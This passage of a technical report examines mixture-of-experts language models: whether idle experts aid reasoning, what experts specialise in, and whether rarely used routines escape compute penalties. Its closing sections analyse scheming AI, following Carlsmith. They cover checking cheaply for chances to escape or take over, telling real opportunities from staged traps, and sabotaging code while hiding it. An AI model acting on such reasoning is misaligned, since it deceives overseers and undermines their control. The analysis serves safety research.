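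Zhao and colleagues also changed k in trained language models, including Mixtral, which normally runs two of eight experts, and had them write short texts that combined several linguistic skills. They conclude that harder combinations need more experts, but the scores are too erratic to rely on. With four skills to combine, Mixtral showed 35 per cent of the skills with one expert, none with two and 60 per cent with three. Mixtral had also been trained only with k set to two.

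### Equal computation in larger models

The strong form of the hypothesis, that idle experts add nothing to reasoning, fails in a larger comparison. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense and a sparse model trained at DeepSeek. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The sparse model had 72 routed experts per layer, six of which ran on each token, plus two shared experts. The table gives the models' scores in per cent.

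| Test | Dense model, 4.1 billion parameters | Sparse model, 26.7 billion parameters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Facts about particular people and things (PopQA) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 8.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 8.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 22.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 13.1 |
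| Writing code (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 11.0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CruxEval) | 28.7 | 34.1 | 5.4 |

The largest gain was in school mathematics, and the gains don't separate clearly into recall and reasoning. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the table can't show which ability benefited more. But it does show that adding experts alone can make a model much better at mathematics, without more computation per token.

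The sparse model had only about 10 training tokens per parameter, half the ratio at which mathematics scores peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' study. The comparison doesn't contradict their result, because testing only two models can't show whether scores peak somewhere between them. A model with fewer experts might have done even better at mathematics.

Evidence from smaller models is mixed. In *MoRE*, Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) designed a router that needs less computation and used the savings to add more experts. At equal active computation, their models could memorise larger phone books. In ordinary language models, going from 128 to 1,536 experts raised TriviaQA scores from 16.6 to 20.2, but it also raised HellaSwag from 36.9 to 42.3 and a test of easy science questions from 56.3 to 63.3. In their largest pair of models, with 1,024 and 8,192 experts, most differences were small.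 Wong and colleagues count common sense and school science as reasoning, but these tests don't require long calculations, so we can infer little about mathematics from the results.

*MobileMoE* (2026), a study of models small enough for phones, found that mixture-of-experts models had the greatest advantage over dense models in knowledge and reading comprehension. The dense models came from other developers, however, so differences in training data may have contributed. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining several statements in a text. Mixtral, with about 12 billion of its 47 billion parameters active, performed about as well as a dense model with 13 billion. This result fits the view that active parameters determine reasoning, but it comes from a single sparse model.

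### What written steps add

The obvious objection to the hypothesis is that many capable reasoning models are very sparse. DeepSeek-R1 runs 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B runs 4 of 128 experts per layer, according to *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026). *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 routed experts per layer and runs 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters.

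These models can solve a problem over several passes. In a model with 61 layers, such as K2, a token passes through every layer once before the model must choose the next token. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result from the first layer onwards when it produces the next token. An answer of 1,000 tokens involves 61,000 layer passes in total, and each token can build on those before it. Writing out steps therefore makes long sequential calculations possible, which adding experts does not.

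In the length-2 path problem, writing out intermediate steps can make up for a narrow model. A one-layer model whose vectors are too short to compare two lists at once could, in principle, go through the vertices one by one and write down whether each is connected to both endpoints. It would need more tokens instead of longer vectors.

Reasoning at length takes much more computation. According to *RapidMoE* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solves 96 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but writes 9,363 tokens per answer on average, compared with fewer than 2,048 for models that don't reason at length. Sparsity reduces the computation needed for each token. Leaving attention aside, a dense model with all 671 billion parameters active would use as much computation on 516 tokens as R1 uses on 9,363.

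Writing out the steps doesn't make each one reliable, though, and a model that often makes mistakes within single steps may still fail. This could be why majority voting didn't help Nakamura and colleagues' sparsest models catch up with denser ones. Voting also adds computation in parallel, since none of the 128 answers gets longer or builds on another. Their experiments therefore didn't test whether long written reasoning, like R1's, would help sparse models catch up. R1's high score doesn't answer this either, because we don't know how well a denser model with the same active parameters and training would have done.

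Looped transformers add sequential steps in another way, by repeating their layers. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds that the sparser a model is, the more times it should repeat its layers to reach the lowest loss for a given training budget. This suggests that idle experts and extra steps complement each other.

### A stored fact is not a shortcut

Idle experts could mainly improve recall without making a model favour heuristics. Storing an answer is a heuristic only when a general method could have produced it. A person's phone number can't be calculated from their name, so a model that stores the number hasn't avoided any reasoning. By contrast, a model can either memorise that 17 × 24 is 408 or work it out. The phone-book experiments measure memory, so they don't show what a sparse model does when it could either store an answer or calculate it.

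Mathematics problems are a better test. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on similar new problems. In models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for sparse models than for dense ones of the same total size, although every model was trained on the old problems only once. The sparse models may have stored parts of the solutions. But a larger gap doesn't show that storing them displaced a general method, because a model can memorize old problems and still solve new ones just as well.

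Better recall can leave more room for reasoning. Language models often take several early layers to recognise a familiar phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". Cheng and colleagues gave their sparse model a table that supplies a stored vector for each short sequence of tokens. They removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer to keep the total size the same, and the number of active parameters did not change either. Scores rose by 1.9 points on TriviaQA, 5.0 on mixed reasoning and 2.4 on competition mathematics. The vectors in the new model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the original, which suggests that the table did some of the early layers' work and left more of the later layers for other calculations.

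The table couldn't replace the experts altogether. In smaller models, loss was lowest when 75 to 80 per cent of the idle parameters remained in experts, and it rose as the table took a larger share. Within that limit, the computation saved on recall went into reasoning, which is one way a tight compute budget can work.

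## What experts specialise in and where general computation sits

Some computation, such as keeping track of grammar, is useful on nearly every token, while other computation is useful on only a few. If most experts in a mixture-of-experts model held facts and narrow rules, general-purpose reasoning would have to sit either in the parts that every token passes through or in a few experts that the router picks for almost every token. Some developers build such general experts on purpose, and researchers disagree about whether they also form on their own.

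### The case for shared experts

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) described two faults in models with 8 or 16 large experts per layer. Each expert receives many unrelated kinds of token, so it has to store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters. Tokens that go to different experts also often need the same knowledge, so several experts learn it separately.

Their remedy for the first fault was to cut the experts into smaller ones and run more of them. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is cut into four, the router picks 8 of 64, which gives about 4.4 billion combinations with the same number of parameters and the same FLOPs. For the second fault they added shared experts. To keep computation constant, the router picks one routed expert fewer for each shared one:

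y = Σ Eⱼ(x) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) over the selected ones

A shared expert has no routing weight and uses the same number of FLOPs on every token, whatever the network has learned. It provides a fixed place for computation that tokens have in common, but it doesn't reward the network for computing less.

Dai and colleagues tested the design in models with two billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They started with a model that ran 2 of 16 experts. Making one expert shared raised scores on most benchmarks, and splitting the experts into smaller ones raised scores further. The full design, with one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed ones, had a loss of 1.808 on the Pile, a varied collection of texts, compared with 1.867 for the original model. Changing the number of shared experts hardly affected the loss, which was 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

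They then switched off the shared expert in the trained model and let the router pick an eighth routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83 per cent rise in perplexity. The shared expert had evidently learned something that the routed experts lacked. But the routed experts had trained beside it from the start and never had to learn the same thing, so the test doesn't show whether a model does better with a shared expert than without one.

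*On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of the design, that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same accuracy. The error for a shared expert shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples, so 16 times as much data halves it. The error for a routed expert shrinks more slowly.

### Models that do without them

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got the opposite result. Their model with a shared expert and 3 of 31 routed experts active did slightly worse than one with 4 of 32 routed experts active. They attribute this to a loss of flexibility, since the shared expert reduces the number of possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. But DeepSeek's first experiment reduced the number in the same proportion, from 120 to 15, and the model improved. Something else must explain the disagreement, such as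 the training data or the size of the experts.

Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in experts that run more often than others, or even always. They would prefer the model to learn this uneven use itself, but a load-balancing loss discourages it.

Developers still disagree about whether to include a shared expert. Qwen3-235B-A22B runs 8 of 128 experts and has no shared expert. According to Li, its developers rely on balancing over the global batch to let commonly used abilities form among the routed experts. Li describes the shared path as optional in the typical design of 2026. Kimi K2 and the sparse DeepSeek model in the previous section both have shared experts. Shared experts also have a hardware advantage, because they can process a token while the copies bound for routed experts are still travelling between chips.

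Since models with and without shared experts perform about equally well, the general computation in a model like Qwen3 must happen somewhere else.

### A "standing committee" of routed experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that general computation happens in a small group of routed experts, which they call a standing committee. Su and colleagues had earlier identified individual "super experts" that are disproportionately active, while Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for groups that stay the same across subjects.

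They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains. The method has four steps:

1. For each question, record the weight that the router gives to every expert in a layer, by default at the last token of the prompt.
2. Average the weights over each domain and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
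4. Of these, keep the experts that offer the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable one.

They applied it to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, leaving out the last model's two built-in shared experts. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. The researchers conclude that specialisation is much less common than people believe.

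DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six routed experts on each token, so if the six had equal weights, any four would account for 67 per cent of the total. This makes the large share less surprising. The table compares some of the reported shares with this equal-weight calculation.

| Model and layer | Routed experts per token | Committee members | Share if weights were equal | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
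| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 6 | 3 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 8 | 2 | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 50.9% |

The same applies to the study's measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when one expert gets all the weight. If a layer always picked the same k of its N experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N. That is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3, compared with reported averages of 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang, Xu and colleagues take Qwen3's higher figure as a sign that larger pools of experts strengthen the committee, but most of the difference follows from k and N.

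What remains to be explained is why nearly every question, whatever its subject, led to the same experts.

### One token per question

The choice of token may be the reason. Multiple-choice prompts often end in fixed wording such as "Answer:", and if these did, the study compared the same token in every subject. Attention will have added information about the question to that token's vector, but the model uses the vector for the same task each time, predicting the letter of an answer.

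Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why similar vectors must lead to similar routing. With rᵢ for expert i's router weights, its scores for two tokens x and x′ differ by

sᵢ − sᵢ′ = rᵢ · (x − x′)

The difference between expert i's scores for two vectors can't be larger than the length of its router vector rᵢ times the distance between the two vectors. Vectors that are close together therefore get similar scores from every expert. Distant vectors can also get similar scores, because they can differ in a direction that the router ignores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed both points in five models. They suggest that committees reflect information that the tested texts share, such as syntax. They also found that, in the deeper layers, a model can use almost the same experts for unrelated prompts while processing them, but different experts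 once it starts generating text.

Load balancing is another reason to doubt that a committee dominates the whole text. If use is roughly equal over all tokens, 4 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 64 routed experts do about 6 per cent of the routed work. They can do 70 per cent of it at one position only if they do much less elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues counted OLMoE's routing over all tokens and found fairly even use on C4, a large collection of web pages, but on scientific papers one expert in the first layer received nearly every token.

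Some members of an MMLU committee could be experts in answering multiple-choice questions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, listed for six models the neurons that contribute most to a layer's output on different kinds of text. Two samples with the same content and format shared 61 to 67 per cent of these neurons on average. When the content was the same but one sample was multiple-choice and the other free text, they shared only 35 per cent.

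Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis on ordinary text, using 1,000 web pages in ten languages and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, which had 12 to 66 per cent of the weight, but most of their members were different. Of the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, eight have one expert in both committees and six have none. The MMLU committees in these 14 layers have 32 members in total, so a quarter of them reappear. Committees of the same sizes drawn at random would share about one member across all 14 layers, so there seems to be a small core that doesn't depend on the type of text.

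Committee membership also depends on k, the number of experts used per token. When the researchers ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39 per cent of the original members stayed in the committee, and with four experts, 17 per cent did.

### What masking the committee broke

The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang, Xu and colleagues set the routing weights of one layer's committee to zero in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaled the other weights and ran MMLU again. The table's last column shows the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered.

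| Masked layer | Experts masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 2 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

The effect is large, given that the committee in layer 10 is a single expert out of 64. But a loss of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell below the level of guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so a model with no knowledge or reasoning would still score about 25 per cent if it could pick a letter. Masking may also have disrupted the model's ability to put an answer in the required form.

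The experiment also needs a control. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare the committee with random experts or with other experts used as heavily. Dai and colleagues had found that their design performs much worse when they block the routed experts that rank highest for each token. Committee members rank near the top at the token where the model is about to answer, so removing another top-ranked expert there might do just as much damage.

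The claim that committees control reasoning is based on which words activate them. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose" repeatedly went to the same experts in the committee, and so did "the", "a" and "in". An expert that runs on "suppose" may only be processing that word, so its activity there does not show whether it takes part in the reasoning that follows.

### Experts that close brackets

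In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that experts carry out narrow tasks. They began with individual neurons, which in dense networks often respond to several unrelated concepts. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from the outputs of a few neurons. If a single neuron is enough, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept.

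Across 12 models, single neurons in experts did this better than single neurons in dense networks. OLMoE even beat a dense model with about the same total number of parameters, all of them active. The advantage grew with routing sparsity. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 94 per cent of routed experts are idle on each token, did better than those in Mixtral, where 75 per cent are idle.

The comparison probably overstates this trend. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens for each concept but kept only those that the router sent to the expert under test. With balanced routing, that leaves about 625 tokens for an expert in OLMoE and 313 for one in Qwen3, and a quarter of these served as the test set. They then used the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts and Qwen3 has 6,144, while a dense network has one feed-forward block per layer. More candidates and smaller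 test sets both make a high score by chance more likely. The router also does some of the sorting before the classifier runs.

Next, the researchers described what whole experts do, in selected layers of three models. For each expert they found the 20 passages with the largest outputs and had a language model summarise the expert's role in a sentence. A second language model then used the summary to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. Most experts scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Among the roles were:

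- closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics
- continuing chemical names after endings such as "-amine"
- completing phrases such as "and the like"
- expanding abbreviations from the rules of role-playing games
- naming the provinces and counties of Iran

These summaries are based on the passages where an expert has its strongest effect, so they could miss weaker effects that it has more often.

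To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues took 30 experts in OLMoE and wrote 20 prompts to suit each one. In most cases, the expert was one of the eight that most raised the probability of the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert, though random selection would include it only 12.5 per cent of the time. Their control is less informative, because the router left the expert out in 80 per cent of cases on prompts written for other experts, while balanced routing would leave out any given expert 87.5 per cent of the time.

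The researchers also asked whether experts specialise in broad subjects or narrow ones. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related words and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10, and they concluded that these experts perform narrow tasks. Some of that gap is inevitable, because splitting a group can increase this kind of difference but never reduce it. For example, if a layer promotes "dog" and "cat" equally often but one of its experts promotes only "dog", the expert looks average when all animals are in one group and specialised when the two words are in separate groups. Only the size of the gap is therefore evidence of narrow specialisation.

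### Broad domains divided into subfields

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what each expert contributes to a layer's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the layer's output from a few features in a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as import statements in Java code. They trained autoencoders with about a million features for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

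A layer's output is the weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature splits exactly between them:

f = Σ gⱼ(w · Eⱼ(x)) + b

Here w holds the feature's weights and b is a constant. If two experts contribute 3 and 1 to a feature and the rest contribute nothing, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20 per cent. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each share would be 0.8 per cent.

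Between 57 and 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85 per cent had one or two. Routing weights alone don't explain this, because in layer 30 the highest-weighted expert on a token had 23 per cent of the weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of that feature. About half of the features that an expert dominated had no other dominant expert, and no expert overlapped widely with the rest.

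The language model GPT-5.5 then labelled the 128 experts in layer 30 and sorted the labels into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts, text form 21, and mathematics and reasoning 20. Text form covers punctuation, document structure and other things not tied to a subject. Experts within a domain specialised in different subfields. The table gives the share of an expert's features that fit its theme, and the share of all other experts' features that fit the same theme.

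| Expert | Theme | Its own features | Other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The 20 pairs of experts that shared the most features were nearly all neighbours in the same domain, such as two experts in punctuation. These results come from a single model, and an autoencoder can split one idea into several features, which would make some themes look more common than they are. The method also counts every feature once, however often it appears in text.

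### Experts with several unrelated jobs

One label in layer 30, "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", combines different fields. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that such mixtures are normal. For each expert in a layer, they found the 20 features that best predict whether the router will pick it, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single field, its features would all fall into one group. Randomly chosen features would fall into 16.6 groups on average. The average was 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts are more coherent than a random collection of features, but most of them cover many topics.

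Lasy and colleagues suggest that sharing an expert between unrelated topics limits interference. Java and fitness, for example, rarely occur on the same token, so one expert can store both without mixing them up. Balancing within small batches, which spreads each subject over many experts, may have a similar effect.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found specialised neurons inside experts that handle several kinds of text. They took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. For each kind, 13 to 23 per cent of experts contained 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons important only for that kind. The router also sent more of that kind of text to those experts, so an expert can serve several domains and still matter more to one of them.

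Earlier studies suggested that routing depends mainly on the token itself. In Xue, Zheng and colleagues' *OpenMoE* (2024), many tokens each went to the same few experts whatever the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute this to insufficient training. When they gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code, the word went to much the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral used its eight experts almost equally in every domain. They suspect that its developers started from eight copies of a trained dense block, which would have left the experts with similar knowledge.

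Specialisation by subject may be easier to find in images than in text. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined models that handle both. The vectors for pieces of an image clustered by domain, such as medicine or satellite photography, while those for text clustered more by part of speech.

### Whether the findings fit together

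The three main findings can all be right, because each study measured something different. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured which experts run at one position in a prompt. Herbst and colleagues described when an expert has its largest effect, and Zhuo and colleagues counted the features it drives.

All three teams studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it shows how their results can be compatible. In layer 30, the standing committee is experts 40, 65 and 116, and Zhuo and colleagues place expert 40 among the specialists in competitive programming. The two teams may number the layers differently, one starting from 0 and the other from 1. In that case, the matching committee is experts 24, 57 and 92, and expert 57 is the specialist in front-end web development. Either way, the router ranks a programming expert among its top choices on questions about most other subjects. A single feature, perhaps one that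 marks the end of a question, could make the router select that expert in every MMLU prompt, while hundreds of rarer features about code determine its label.

The researchers' interpretations are harder to reconcile. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a core of general experts surrounded by specialists, but Zhuo and colleagues found no experts whose features overlap with those of all the others. Herbst and colleagues deny that experts specialise in broad domains, which is consistent with one layer having 28 different experts for computing. Whether an expert in Java counts as a domain specialist or a narrow one depends partly on how those terms are defined. The labels are probably too simple, since Lasy and colleagues found many topics in a typical expert.

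### Narrow parts of a general method

An expert that handles a narrow range of topics can still contribute to a general method, so its narrowness alone doesn't show that it stores heuristics or that sparse models favour them.

Addition is a simple example. A table with 200 entries can hold the sum of any two digits, with or without a carry. The table itself only stores answers, but a network that applies it to one column after another can add numbers of any length. Storing every sum of two four-digit numbers instead would take 100 million entries. If an expert held the small table, the labelling methods would describe it as a specialist in adding digits, and the label would not show that it was part of a general procedure.

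The expert that closes LaTeX brackets may work in a similar way. The unmatched opening bracket could be many words earlier, and only attention can bring information about it forward. The residual connection then carries that information to the expert, which raises the probability of the closing bracket. The more general part of the job, finding the unmatched bracket, happens outside the expert.

Every token passes through attention and the residual connections, so these are natural places for general computation. In Kimi K2, the parts that always run, including attention and the shared experts, account for about 35 per cent of the active parameters but only about 1 per cent of all parameters.

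Conversely, an expert that runs on every question may contain only a heuristic. For example, it could make the letters A to D more likely at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. This would be useful in all 57 subjects, and masking the expert would ruin the score without removing any reasoning.

Specialisation also doesn't show that networks favour computation that uses fewer FLOPs, since a narrow expert uses as many as a broad one of the same size.

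To test whether an expert is part of a general procedure, researchers could look for one that runs at the same step of a calculation in problems about money, distances and ages. They could then switch it off and check whether that step fails in all of them while the rest of the reasoning still works. Masking a whole committee of experts and counting wrong answers can't show whether an expert has this general role, and neither can listing the words it responds to.

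## Whether rarely used computation is nearly free

An expert that runs on few tokens adds little to a network's average computation, even if it does a lot of work when it runs. A speed prior that penalises only the average therefore does little to discourage large routines that the network seldom uses. This weakens the hope that speed priors discourage deception, because a deceptive model may only rarely need to do anything an honest one wouldn't.

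### The average cost of a rare routine

Suppose a routine takes c FLOPs and runs on a share p of all tokens. The network also has to decide whether to run it, which takes g FLOPs on every token. The average cost per token is

pc + g

For a rare routine, g can easily be the larger term. Running an expert in Kimi K2 takes 88 million FLOPs, so an expert that ran on one token in a million would average 88 FLOPs per token. But the router scores every expert on every token, which takes 2 × 7,168, or about 14,000, FLOPs per expert. Scoring the expert would therefore take about 160 times as much computation, on average, as running it. Both amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 65 billion FLOPs K2 uses on each token.

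In a dense network, how often a routine is needed (p) does not affect the average computation per token, because the routine's multiplications run on every token. A top-k layer skips unselected experts, but it always runs k of them, so a rarely used expert, when selected, replaces another of the same size. The average therefore depends on p only in networks that can vary the number of experts or loops per token.

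Suppose such a network pays a penalty of λ per FLOP, and the routine lowers the prediction loss by δ on the tokens where it runs. On average it lowers the loss by pδ and adds λ(pc + g) to the penalty, so it is worth having if

δ > λ(c + g/p)

The average compute spent running a routine is proportional to p, the fraction of tokens that use it. The average benefit is too, so p cancels when the two are compared. The compute spent deciding whether to run the routine does not shrink with p, so it is larger relative to the benefit for rare routines. A useless routine is therefore never worth keeping, however rare it is, but the pressure to remove it weakens as it becomes rarer. In a batch of four million tokens, a one-in-a-million routine runs about four times, and the penalty on those four tokens may be lost in the noise of training.

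### Average-case and worst-case speed priors

An average-case speed prior favours the program that uses the least computation on average, among programs that perform equally well. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defines its speed prior by the number of steps a network takes "on an average input". A worst-case speed prior instead favours the program whose maximum computation on any input is lowest.

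Suppose two models both spend 1,000 units of computation on an ordinary token. One of them also has a routine that takes 100,000 units and runs on one token in a million.

| | Without the routine | With the routine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per token | 1,000 | 1,000.1 | 0.01% |
| Most on any token | 1,000 | 101,000 | 10,000% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 units, the routine would add 0.000001 to an average-case penalty and 1 to a worst-case penalty. The first is far too small to notice, while the second is larger than most differences in prediction loss in this report's experiments.

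The worst-case prior also has a gap, because it doesn't penalise computation below the maximum. If one ordinary problem already takes 200,000 units, the model can run the extra routine on any number of easy tokens without raising its maximum. An average-case prior would penalise each of those runs, but a penalty strong enough to remove rare routines would also push the network towards lookup tables.

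The penalties developers have used, including those in ReMoE, Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet, are averaged over the training data, so they would hardly discourage the routine in the table. A fixed k or a maximum number of loops limits the computation on each token, but doesn't penalise computation below that limit. A limit of 1,000 units per token would force a model to spread the routine over at least 100 tokens, for example by writing out its reasoning.

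### What a scheming model would have to compute

A scheming model performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith, in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, lists the extra reasoning that such a model needs:

- deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal
- checking whether the time has come to escape or take over
- optionally, undermining human control in the meantime, for instance by planting weaknesses in code, and hiding the fact

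A model could decide once to do well in training and store that conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning, though storing it would take up parameters. Carlsmith adds that training might then keep the stored conclusion, since it leads to good behaviour, and remove the goal behind it. The model would have to keep checking for an opportunity, since one could come at any time, but it might act on one only once.

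Even constant checking could be cheap if most of it were superficial. Imagine a model that spends 10,000 units on each token. It applies a quick test to every token, follows up the few promising ones with a careful check, and very rarely carries out a plan:

| Step | Units each time | How often | Average units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 1 | every token | 1 |
| Careful check | 10,000 | one token in 10,000 | 1 |
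| Carrying out a plan | 1,000,000 | one token in a billion | 0.001 |

All this adds about 0.02 per cent to the model's computation, and the plan accounts for almost none of that. Developers could raise the share by staging false opportunities. If one token in 100 looked promising enough to check carefully, the checks would average 100 units per token, or 1 per cent of the total. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the added computation depends mainly on how hard it is to tell a real opportunity from a trap.

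### Whether the cost is large enough to matter

Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation.

Carlsmith weighs this against the parameters a scheming model might save by storing a simpler goal. Its goal can be very simple because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith estimates the saving at no more than a million parameters in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. On these figures, the extra reasoning uses more of the model's resources than the simpler goal saves.

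The estimate assumes that the model repeats the decision every time it processes an input. If it made the decision for only one input in a thousand, the average share of the computation would also be 0.0001 per cent. Ten steps out of 10,000 may take less than 0.1 per cent of the FLOPs, because other neurons can work on the task at the same time. A chain of ten neurons in K2's experts, one for each step, would take less than 0.001 per cent of the FLOPs for a token. Carlsmith acknowledges that memory and parallel computation could change the result, and calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

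Scheming is likely to take more reasoning under close supervision. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police set traps and control much of the information people receive. If the model is too cautious, it gives humans time to improve their safeguards. If it puts too much effort into checking, it does worse at its tasks and training penalises it. Active sabotage takes still more reasoning, because a false story has to stay consistent, while an honest model can report what happened.

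However, a model much more capable than its supervisors might recognise traps easily, or it could avoid most of the checking by waiting for an unmistakable opportunity. Carlsmith also accepts that other influences could outweigh differences of this size, such as how much written reasoning a model can do or when its developers stop training.

Reasoning models offer a partial test, since they have plenty of time to scheme. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* observes that DeepSeek-R1 can reason for long enough to consider a takeover, but its written reasoning shows no sign of scheming in ordinary training environments. The essay attributes this mainly to habits of thought learned from human text, and guesses that the extra time needed to scheme doesn't matter for such models. It adds that speed may still matter indirectly, because the same weights produce both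 quick answers and long reasoning, so habits formed when the model has little time to scheme may persist when it has more.

A commenter objected that one OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how its developers would grade it. The examples came from tests that tempt a model to break rules, and a model guessing how it will be graded isn't necessarily pursuing a hidden goal. But if training allows that much reasoning about something other than the task, a few extra steps of scheming would hardly be noticeable.

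### Rare routines have to share an expert

A routine that takes almost no computation on average still has to be stored somewhere. With balanced routing, each of K2's 384 experts processes 8/384 of tokens, or about 20,800 in every million. If an expert held only a routine needed for one token in a million, the balancing method would keep raising that expert's bias until the router sent it other tokens. The routine therefore has to share an expert with more common ones.

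*Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) offers some evidence of such sharing. It uses 14 numbers to describe when each of the 256 experts in every layer of a Qwen model was active in correct solutions to mathematics problems. Four are for the type of step, such as addition or multiplication, and ten are for how far the solution had progressed. The average similarity between two experts in the same layer was above 0.886 in every layer, where 1 means identical proportions. This suggests that experts don't specialise in one type of arithmetic step, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable, because two experts with different jobs would look alike if both jobs came up throughout the solutions.

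In theory, many rare routines can fit into the same weights, even in a dense network. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea to small circuits that each carry out a calculation, and finds that the number that fit grows with the number of weights rather than neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives an approximate upper limit. If the network has D neurons per layer, each circuit is d neurons wide, and z circuits are active at once, then, leaving out logarithms and constants, the largest number of circuits is

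T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

A network with 4,096 neurons per layer could hold 256 circuits, each 16 neurons wide, if every circuit had its own neurons. With superposition, it could hold about 4,096 circuits if four were active at once, but only 1,024 if eight were. The limit comes from interference between active circuits, so the network can hold more circuits if each is rarely used.

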